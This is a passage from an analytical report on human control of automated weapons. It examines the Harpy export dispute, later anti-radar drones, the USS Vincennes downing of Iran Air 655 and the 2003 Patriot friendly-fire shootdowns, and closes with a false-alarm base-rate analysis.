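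The Pentagon demanded that Israel keep the drones. Douglas Feith, its undersecretary for policy, was reportedly outraged that Israel had not told Washington about the original sale, and called for the resignation of the top civil servant in Israel's defence ministry. Israel replied that the Harpy was its own design and contained no American subsystems, so the United States had no technology to protect.

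But Washington had other leverage through the programme to develop the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. Israel had joined it in 2003 and expected early access to the aircraft. According to Dawn, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in April 2005 that the United States had suspended Israel from the programme. In The Forward's *US Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*, a Pentagon spokesman said that Israel was still a partner, but that there was some technology the Americans were "not comfortable sharing" until the two sides had settled the matter. Haaretz reported that by June Washington was also demanding details of more than 60 other Israeli security deals with China.

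On 12 August 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the US secretary of defence, and his Israeli counterpart, Shaul Mofaz, signed a classified memorandum on sensitive exports. The two governments announced the agreement four days later. *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*, on the United Nations' website, reported that Israel's ambassador called the agreement's main principle "mutual consultation" and that a Pentagon spokesman said the United States would not have a veto over Israeli sales. The United States then restored Israel's access to F-35 technology in stages, and in November Israel said it was back in the programme.

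Accounts differ on what happened to the drones. The most common is that Israel returned them to China in 2005 without an upgrade, which fits the compromise that the Israeli newspaper Globes described in *Harpy UAV compromise with US* before the agreement. However, Defense Industry Daily says Israel eventually complied with the demand not to send them back. According to the Arms Control Association, Haaretz had reported in June that Israel would keep the components and expected to compensate China. Perhaps only some of the equipment went back.

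The American objection was about the military balance with China. AFP's *Israel, US Resolve Row Over China Arms Deal* (2005) described a fear that China could use advanced technology against Taiwan, and American forces would probably have been attacked too if they had helped defend it. Feith later told The Forward (*Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*) that the United States had been "concerned globally about China's military buildup" and had raised the same problem with Russia and the European Union. None of the officials quoted in these reports complained that the Harpy chose its own targets. The remedy was consultation about exports, with no conditions on how China might use the drones it already had. The memorandum is classified and may say more, but officials had no obvious reason to hide a worry about autonomy.

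The earlier American record points the same way, since the Pentagon had ordered its own evaluation of the Harpy in 1988.

The upgrade would have raised a question about control. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials particularly feared new sensors that might find radars even when they were switched off. This would have removed a simple defence for American crews, who could no longer hide by going silent. It would also have weakened the limit that makes the Harpy fairly predictable. A weapon that can attack silent objects needs another way to recognise them, and it no longer has a signal to show that the target is operating. Only the loss of the crews' defence came up in the public dispute.

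### Later anti-radar drones

Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, first displayed its own radar-hunting drone, the Chien Hsiang, in 2017. It looks so much like the Harpy that some analysts call it a near-copy, but the institute says the resemblance is a coincidence. Taiwan's air force set aside about $2.5 billion for a five-year programme, and Watts and Bode report that the institute planned to deliver 104 of the drones by 2025. One trailer can carry 12 of them.

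Watts and Bode cite analysts who think that the Chien Hsiang can attack radars without a human in the loop. Like the Harpy, it reportedly breaks off its attack when the radar goes silent and circles in case the radar comes back on. Watts and Bode give its endurance as five hours. Some accounts say 100 hours, but that is hard to believe because a drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres would have to average 10 kilometres an hour. At the illustrative rate used above, a drone flying for five hours would have a 10% chance of meeting an emitter it should not attack.

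That chance is more than theoretical where the drone is likely to be used. The institute's promotional material shows it attacking what appears to be a Chinese aircraft carrier group. The waters around Taiwan are full of merchant ships, nearly all of which navigate by radar, and several countries' armed forces operate there. Limiting the drone to military radars would still rule out most of what it might encounter. But it would need a much better target library than it would over a desert, and planners would be less likely to find an area containing only intended targets.

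IAI has combined its two designs in the Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, which has both a radar-seeking receiver and cameras. It can stay in the air for at least 80 minutes, much less than the larger drones. The receiver can detect a radar and point the camera at it, so the operator doesn't have to search for the target and can look at it before approving the attack. This would solve the problem of the schoolyard, at least in good visibility and with a working data link.

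IAI, however, offers the Mini Harpy with either a "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation. In the sources that Watts and Bode collected, the drone could autonomously attack only targets that transmit, and an operator had to guide it against anything else. IAI's newer brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". Read literally, this describes a drone that can attack on its own without being limited to radars. But it may be loose sales language, and "automatic" may still leave the final approval to a person.

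## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Human control did not prevent the American cruiser USS Vincennes from mistakenly shooting down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike a Harpy without a data link, which attacks unsupervised, the ship had a room full of people watching, and its captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch himself. His crew had told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis air defence system had tracked a climbing aircraft the whole time.

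Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Analysts recovered the ship's instrument data from its magnetic tapes, but Fogarty did not have the airliner's flight recorders, and he worked for the command whose ship had fired. His inquiry is therefore a better guide to what the ship's instruments recorded than to who was to blame.

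### What Aegis left to people

Aegis combines a powerful radar with computers that keep a record, or "track", of each object the radar detects. Crews program it with if-then rules before a deployment, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper. A rule can refer to an object's position, speed, course, identity and transponder reply. If an object matches the rules for a threat, Aegis can choose a weapon and fire by itself, but the Navy requires a person to approve the launch. A key switch can also disable the missile launchers.

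Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, and its operators could not tell an object's size from the radar. To distinguish an airliner from a fighter, the crew had to combine the aircraft's altitude, speed, route, transponder code and response to radio calls. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his review of the inquiry that identification was "still a matter for human judgment".

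### What the crew expected

American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit one of the warships, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain had watched the jet and decided not to fire. New rules then made clear that commanders did not have to wait for an attack before defending their ships. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

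The crew's routine work may have strengthened this expectation. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. A crew could easily have concluded that the aircraft they challenged would nearly always be military, although more than a thousand airliners crossed the region every week.

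The crew of the Vincennes was also already in its first battle. Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT the ship opened fire on a group of boats. At 06:50 one of its two main guns jammed, and officers turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which Rogers was directing the battle. Rogers thought the boats were the most immediate danger and relied on his officers to track the aircraft.

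### The seven minutes

Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 06:47. The table compares the Aegis data with what crew members reported at the time or later remembered. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Altitude in the Aegis data | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | Have classed the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
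| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | One officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire; one operator later recalls reporting a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Rogers has ordered the launch; several people recall an altitude of 6,000 to 8,000 ft |

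Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

Some of the crew were reading the altitude correctly. In radio warnings to the aircraft, they gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Shortly afterward, others in the same room told the captain it was descending.

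### How the crew's reports departed from the data

The crew misidentified the aircraft before making an error about its altitude. A transponder answers coded radio queries from other stations. Only military aircraft reply in the format called Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III. But one operator had aimed a separate indicator at the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and had not adjusted it for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still checking for replies at the distance of the airport as the airliner flew away. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, and the indicator probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. It showed a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

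The code was genuine and the crew knew what it meant, but it came from another aircraft, so a perfect target library would not have prevented this error. Another operator queried the airliner again and received only a Mode III reply, which did not rule out a fighter because a fighter could send one too.

This second operator, whose job was to keep the officers informed, was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry also offered simpler explanations. He may have called out only the distance, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have misread his display and swapped the two.

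*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) points to a change of track number. The Vincennes first recorded the airliner as track 4474. Aegis then automatically adopted 4131, the number used by the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, and 4474 passed to an American attack plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft. The tapes give this explanation some support. At 06:52 one operator briefly called up 4474, when the attack plane was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, when it was about 380. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the inquiry's timeline does not show that the operator who reported the descent made this mistake.

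The crew's reports of a descent may rest partly on false memory. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the inquiry traced one of these memories to the wreck, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The crew's version shaped the first official account. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Crowe had publicly described an aircraft descending at 7,500 feet and 520 miles an hour.

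The displays made these errors harder to catch. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, which could not show live altitude. Someone had to read that from a smaller console display. The large screens did show labels that the crew typed in, including "F-14", so the captain could see his crew's wrong conclusion more easily than the altitude that might have made him doubt it. A large screen also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was three to four miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers found this suspicious because he thought airliners kept to the centre.

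Rogers's adviser on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him and did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who reported the descent. Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air defence, to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over coordinating the air defence team. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, concluded that the change had removed a second check on the team's reports. The voice circuit that carried those reports was also overloaded, partly because other stations had joined it.

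### Whether the false reports changed the decision

Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted it. He said the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, also reports his point that Rogers already had his superior's permission to fire. Crowe further argued that without the military code the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty's inquiry, however, concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

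Crowe meant to defend the crew, but his argument makes the procedure look worse. If the correct altitude and transponder code would have changed nothing, an ordinary airliner had almost no way to show it was harmless. The other signs of hostility were that it had taken off from a shared airport, was flying towards the ship and did not answer the Navy's warnings, all of which were also consistent with a scheduled flight to Dubai. The inquiry thought that the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

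The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, tracked the same aircraft with older equipment and decided it was not a threat. He considered its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of any fighter radar signal and the pattern of earlier flights. His decision shows that someone could reach the right answer in the time available, but it is weaker evidence that Aegis caused the error, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Communication failed on the Sides as well. Two of its crew recalled identifying a commercial flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them.

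### The case for relying on the machine

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues that the passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted Aegis. The system had the right altitude and transponder code, but people replaced them with wrong ones. Montgomery also worries more broadly that supersonic missiles now leave crews only seconds to react, so requiring human approval may introduce errors and come too late to save the ship.

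There is a strong case for automating the handling of information. Even a computer unable to fire by itself could have shown that the aircraft was climbing, kept the transponder query aimed at it, and warned the captain that nothing in the track data supported the F-14 label.

It is much less clear that a fully automatic Aegis would have spared Flight 655. The outcome would have depended on the rules the crew had programmed. A rule to fire only on descending aircraft with military codes would have protected the airliner, but a rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft within ten miles would have destroyed it. A rule can also use an aircraft's identity, and the crew had already entered this one into the system as an F-14. The system could have fired because of the same human mistake, with no captain to hesitate at 20 miles. The data can also be wrong, as they were when American Patriot batteries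 shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

### When human approval is nominal

Bode and Watts use Flight 655 to argue that human control can become "meaningless" even when a person makes the final decision. They say real control requires three things besides the ability to call off an attack: operators must understand how the system reaches its results and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output. They object to treating such accidents as simple human error, because designers and commanders have given operators a role that is too complex for the time available.

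The crew of the Vincennes only partly met these conditions. The operator who found the military code apparently did not realise that his indicator was still set to receive signals from the airport. Rogers did not normally read his own console and had little chance to question his officers while he was fighting the boats.

The captain had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles, and his air adviser asked to do so. He waited because the ship had detected no radar signal that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. His approval was therefore a real decision, unlike that of the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who fires whenever a light bulb comes on. But he based it on false reports that he had no time to check.

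The approval of the captain's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, was closer to a formality. Less was aboard a flagship in Bahrain without a usable live data link. The Vincennes's officers told him that an F-14 was approaching, and he agreed to the attack on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He could not check their report, so a second person approved the attack without adding any new information.

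Bode and Watts also make the broader claim that decades of automation in air defence have eroded human control. Flight 655 is weaker evidence for this, since the crew, not Aegis, identified the aircraft, and they could have made many of their mistakes with much simpler equipment. The inquiry does support Bode and Watts on one point, observing that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". The Vincennes could destroy an aircraft that nobody on board had identified by sight. The problem is worse for the short-range defences in Bode and Watts's survey, many of which can go from detection to firing in about six seconds when they run automatically, while Rogers had more than 30 times as long.

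### Accountability and changes to the system

In a statement on the day of the accident, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). In August the Pentagon admitted errors but cleared the captain and crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air adviser for failing to check what he told Rogers, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the secretary of defence agreed. The inquiry held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. Montgomery writes that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters when it began firing on the boats, although its radio warnings described it as a ship in international waters. According to EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane*, the United States compensated the victims' families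 in 1996 without fully acknowledging responsibility.

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person involved in the decision partly so that someone can be held responsible for it. In the Vincennes case, investigators could name the people who made each decision, but the Pentagon punished no one. The inquiry had found that they acted reasonably on the information they had, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

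The inquiry's recommendations mostly concerned the information reaching the decision-maker. It asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way for the transponder query to follow the selected aircraft. It also proposed exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, so that crews could practise holding fire. Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays, but that specialists still question whether even the best-trained crew could cope with so much data under stress.

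## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The mistakes in Iraq in 2003 began in the computer, unlike those aboard the Vincennes, where the computer tracked the airliner correctly but the crew misidentified it. During the American-led invasion, the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice misclassified a friendly jet as an enemy missile, and soldiers who had learned to trust the system accepted the classification. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. On 24 March an American F-16 fired a radar-hunting missile at a Patriot battery, disabling its radar but injuring nobody.

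This account covers only these three events and is not a complete list of Patriot's errors or of radar-hunting missiles that hit the wrong target.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with two operators, and it reports to a battalion command post. The computer uses flight path and other characteristics to classify each object the radar detects as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. To identify friendly aircraft, the battery sends a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which their transponders should answer automatically.

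Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot later in the 1970s. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of mistakes because they would have switched it on only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is busier and objects are easier to confuse.

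When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies that Hawley worked on had found the software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The policy changed during the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was proud of the system afterward and kept using the mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against this, to no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

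Hawley therefore has a stake in the view that misplaced trust and poor training were to blame. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, Hawley (2007) also concedes that his own profession missed the two biggest problems. Effective human supervision was becoming harder, and operators needed far more expertise than the Army was giving them.

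According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, the batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The crews were therefore limited to certain classes of target, much as users of the Harpy are. This limit did not protect the two jets because the computer classified them as missiles of the permitted kinds.

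### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in GMT, the date that official accounts give). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

As the pilot began to descend towards the base, the jet's flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

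The battery queried the object and received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, so it could query only in the encrypted Mode 4. The board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the transponder had lost power, it presumably would not have answered in either mode.

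A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, because the lack of a reply was one of the computer's criteria for recognising a hostile missile. The operators' check was therefore weaker than it looked, since the crew could easily take the lack of a reply as confirmation of a classification that was already partly based on it.

The operators had about a minute to decide, according to the board. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, but only in passing, and he may be timing a shorter part of the sequence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon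 chose its own target.

The crew fired in self-defence, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It also thought that if they had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Other people had already missed chances to prevent the accident. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft, but whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. If they had, the Tornado might have taken a different route. There was also a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed. The board listed eight contributory factors. US Central Command, which ran the war, put more emphasis on the transponder. It concluded that the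 Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody was disciplined.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a HARM homing missile that hit the radar, according to a Central Command spokesman (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). An official told AFP that the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery (Dawn, *F-16 attacks Patriot radar*, 2003).

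It is unclear how close the Patriot came to shooting. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) cites a Washington Post report that the battery had apparently locked on and "prepared to fire". The Defense Science Board says only that the Americans in the aircraft mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Both accounts may be true, since a pilot warned of a radar lock has little time to find out whose radar it is.

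The loss of the Tornado may also have made the pilot more likely to see a Patriot as a danger. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes aircrews trying to avoid Patriot batteries during the war, but it is a later account and does not establish what this pilot was thinking.

The HARM worked as designed and struck a transmitting military radar, but the radar was friendly. Limiting a weapon to military radars does not protect friendly ones, so anyone planning to use a search drone there would have had to keep Patriot signals out of its target library or Patriot batteries out of its search area. A pilot who fires a HARM at a particular radar can in principle ask someone first, but in this case a human still chose the wrong target.

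### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot launch. Hawley explains that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could still classify objects and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting.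 Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley tells the last part differently. In his account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

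If Central Command is right, a person decided to fire because of a false belief. In Hawley's version, nobody decided to fire. Commanders had added an extra decision as a precaution after the first accident, and the person who made it misunderstood what it would do.

Accounts also differ on whether the computer misclassified the jet or tracked a missile that did not exist. Central Command says that the batteries detected the aircraft and mistook it for a missile, but its summary does not explain how. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, so there was no missile, and the crews may never have known that they had hit a jet. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own radar to find the target in the last part of its flight. If the track was false, the interceptor would have searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.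 In that case, an IFF query at the false track could not have helped, because there was no transponder there to answer it.

According to MIT Technology Review, the weapons scientist Theodore Postol thought the interference may have come from batteries standing close together and picking up each other's radar signals. This would have produced false targets, which the computers then matched with real aircraft. His hypothesis would help to explain why more than one battery reported a missile. It is also consistent with a remark in the same article by the defence analyst John Pike, who said the Army had used its batteries in ways it had not practised in peacetime.

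An operator can destroy a Patriot missile in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to destroy the missile. Hawley considered this a judgement made with hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Dennis White, the father of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

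### Radar-hunting weapons and the time to decide

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a radar-hunting weapon, of the kind Tacit Rainbow's designers had tried to build, was attacking their battery. Crews that hesitate under such an attack may lose their radar and possibly their lives, leaving nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles. Switching off the radar to escape would also leave those troops unprotected.

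Fear of anti-radiation missiles shortened the time crews had to decide. A crew that believed a missile was aimed at its battery had about a minute, and the rules let it fire in self-defence without seeking a second opinion. The Ministry of Defence says that the Army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". That was reasonable advice against a real anti-radiation missile, but it was dangerous when a crew mistook a descending Tornado for one, because a few more seconds would probably have corrected the mistake.

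Anti-radiation missiles were also a rather remote threat in Iraq, because aircraft carry most of them and Iraq's air force was not contesting the sky. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost by definition any aircraft in the sky was American or British. If Patriot could not tell a plane from a missile, he argued, its crews needed much more restrictive rules. But the crew of the battery in Kuwait had trained to recognise generic threats, not the particular ones Iraq might pose, and had not practised spotting false alarms.

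Whether to wait depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a commander regards shooting down a friendly crew as ten times as bad as failing to stop a missile aimed at the radar, it makes sense to fire only if the chance that the missile is real exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%. If the commander considers the two outcomes equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. The F-16's attack gives some idea of the harm from waiting too long, since the Army lost a radar but no lives. That is only one case, and a lucky one, and an undefended unit might have suffered far more from the next ballistic missile. But a rule that lets crews fire whenever the computer reports an anti-radiation missile makes sense only if nearly all such reports are true.

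### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The figures suggest crews should have expected many of the reports to be false. In the 30 days the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

With so few real targets, even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the system wrongly reports a missile on one friendly sortie in a thousand, and never misses a real one. It would then give 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so a crew that saw an alarm should think the chance of a real missile only 9 in 50, or 18%. More generally, if the system raises a false alarm on a fraction f of sorties, the chance that any one alarm is real is:

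9 ÷ (9 + 41,000f)

| False alarm rate | False alarms expected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sortie in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

These rates are illustrative, but American Patriot units are known to have carried out 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. Hawley reports the same two errors as 18% of all engagements, a rate the Army found unacceptable. Both figures are correct, but the second better describes how far a crew could trust a decision to shoot.

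The sortie is a crude unit because many flights never came near a Patriot, while several batteries may have tracked others repeatedly. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 coalition batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so that even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. Nine is also too low a count of Iraqi launches. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that an Army document listed 23. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokeswoman who said that Patriot crews had held fire on six missiles because of where they were going to land. If batteries had raised a true alarm for all 23, the share of real alarms in the one-in-a-thousand example would rise from 18% to 36%, which is still far too low to justify automatic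 firing.

The odds that an alarm was real were probably worse for anti-radiation missiles. The board's summary mentions no Iraqi missiles of this type. If there were none, every such alarm was false, regardless of how good the software was.

The same computer could have been reliable in a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly flights. If an enemy fired 500 ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 sorties, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 500 correct alarms and one false one. The Army had designed Patriot's automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks like this. It then used them in Iraq, where almost everything in the sky was friendly, without changing how much the crews relied on the system.

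The arithmetic also helps to explain what went wrong on 2 April, when two batteries seemed to confirm each other. The batteries ran similar software and may have suffered from the same interference. If one cause misled both, the second report added little or nothing to the first. If their errors had been independent, and each battery had a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, both would have been wrong about the same sortie only once in a million. That would almost certainly not have happened in 41,000 sorties, so the command post would have been right to feel sure.

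### Training, trust and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigation files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

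The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that engineers and commanders had made years earlier. Developers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what that would involve or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses and the crews' procedures did not cover this. The Army never tested its assumption that operators would make up for the software's errors.

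Patriot crews practised fixed routines, and instructors judged them by whether they completed the steps. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that nobody should entrust such a deadly system to crews with so little training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research suggesting that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to reach an entry-level expert standard in a complex activity. Patriot operators usually moved to another job long before they became proficient.

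In Hawley's view, the result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. He and his colleagues contrasted it with "positive human control", in which someone decides whether to shoot by consciously working through the problem. This resembles meaningful human control, though they were writing eight years before the talks in Geneva began. The Pentagon already required positive human control of systems like Patriot, but had never clearly defined it. Hawley says that in practice officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

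Automation bias fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the operator approved the recommendation to fire on the F/A-18 "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This is automation bias almost by definition. (It is hard to square with Hawley's own story, in which the launch followed from a misunderstood order. If that is right, the failure was one of knowing what the system would do next.)

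It is less clear what a more sceptical crew would have found in the Tornado case. The flight path and the lack of an IFF reply both pointed to a missile, and the crew had no wider picture to check them against. They would have had reason to doubt the computer only if they knew how broad its criteria were and how often IFF failed, or remembered that Iraq was unlikely to have fired such a weapon. Better training could have taught them this. Working communications might have saved the Tornado even if the crew had been no more sceptical, since the British board thought a crew with a fuller picture would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

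Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. They lose track of the situation while the machine does the work, and their skills fade without practice.

He still saw a case for letting Patriot fire automatically. People who tried to approve each shot against a large salvo of ballistic missiles might be overwhelmed, and a crew that trusts the system too little can get its own side killed. The Defense Science Board rated eight of Patriot's nine engagements with enemy missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of those missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

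### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, required crews to get its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in the war, and by luck Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. The rule protected friendly aircraft largely by keeping Patriot from firing, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

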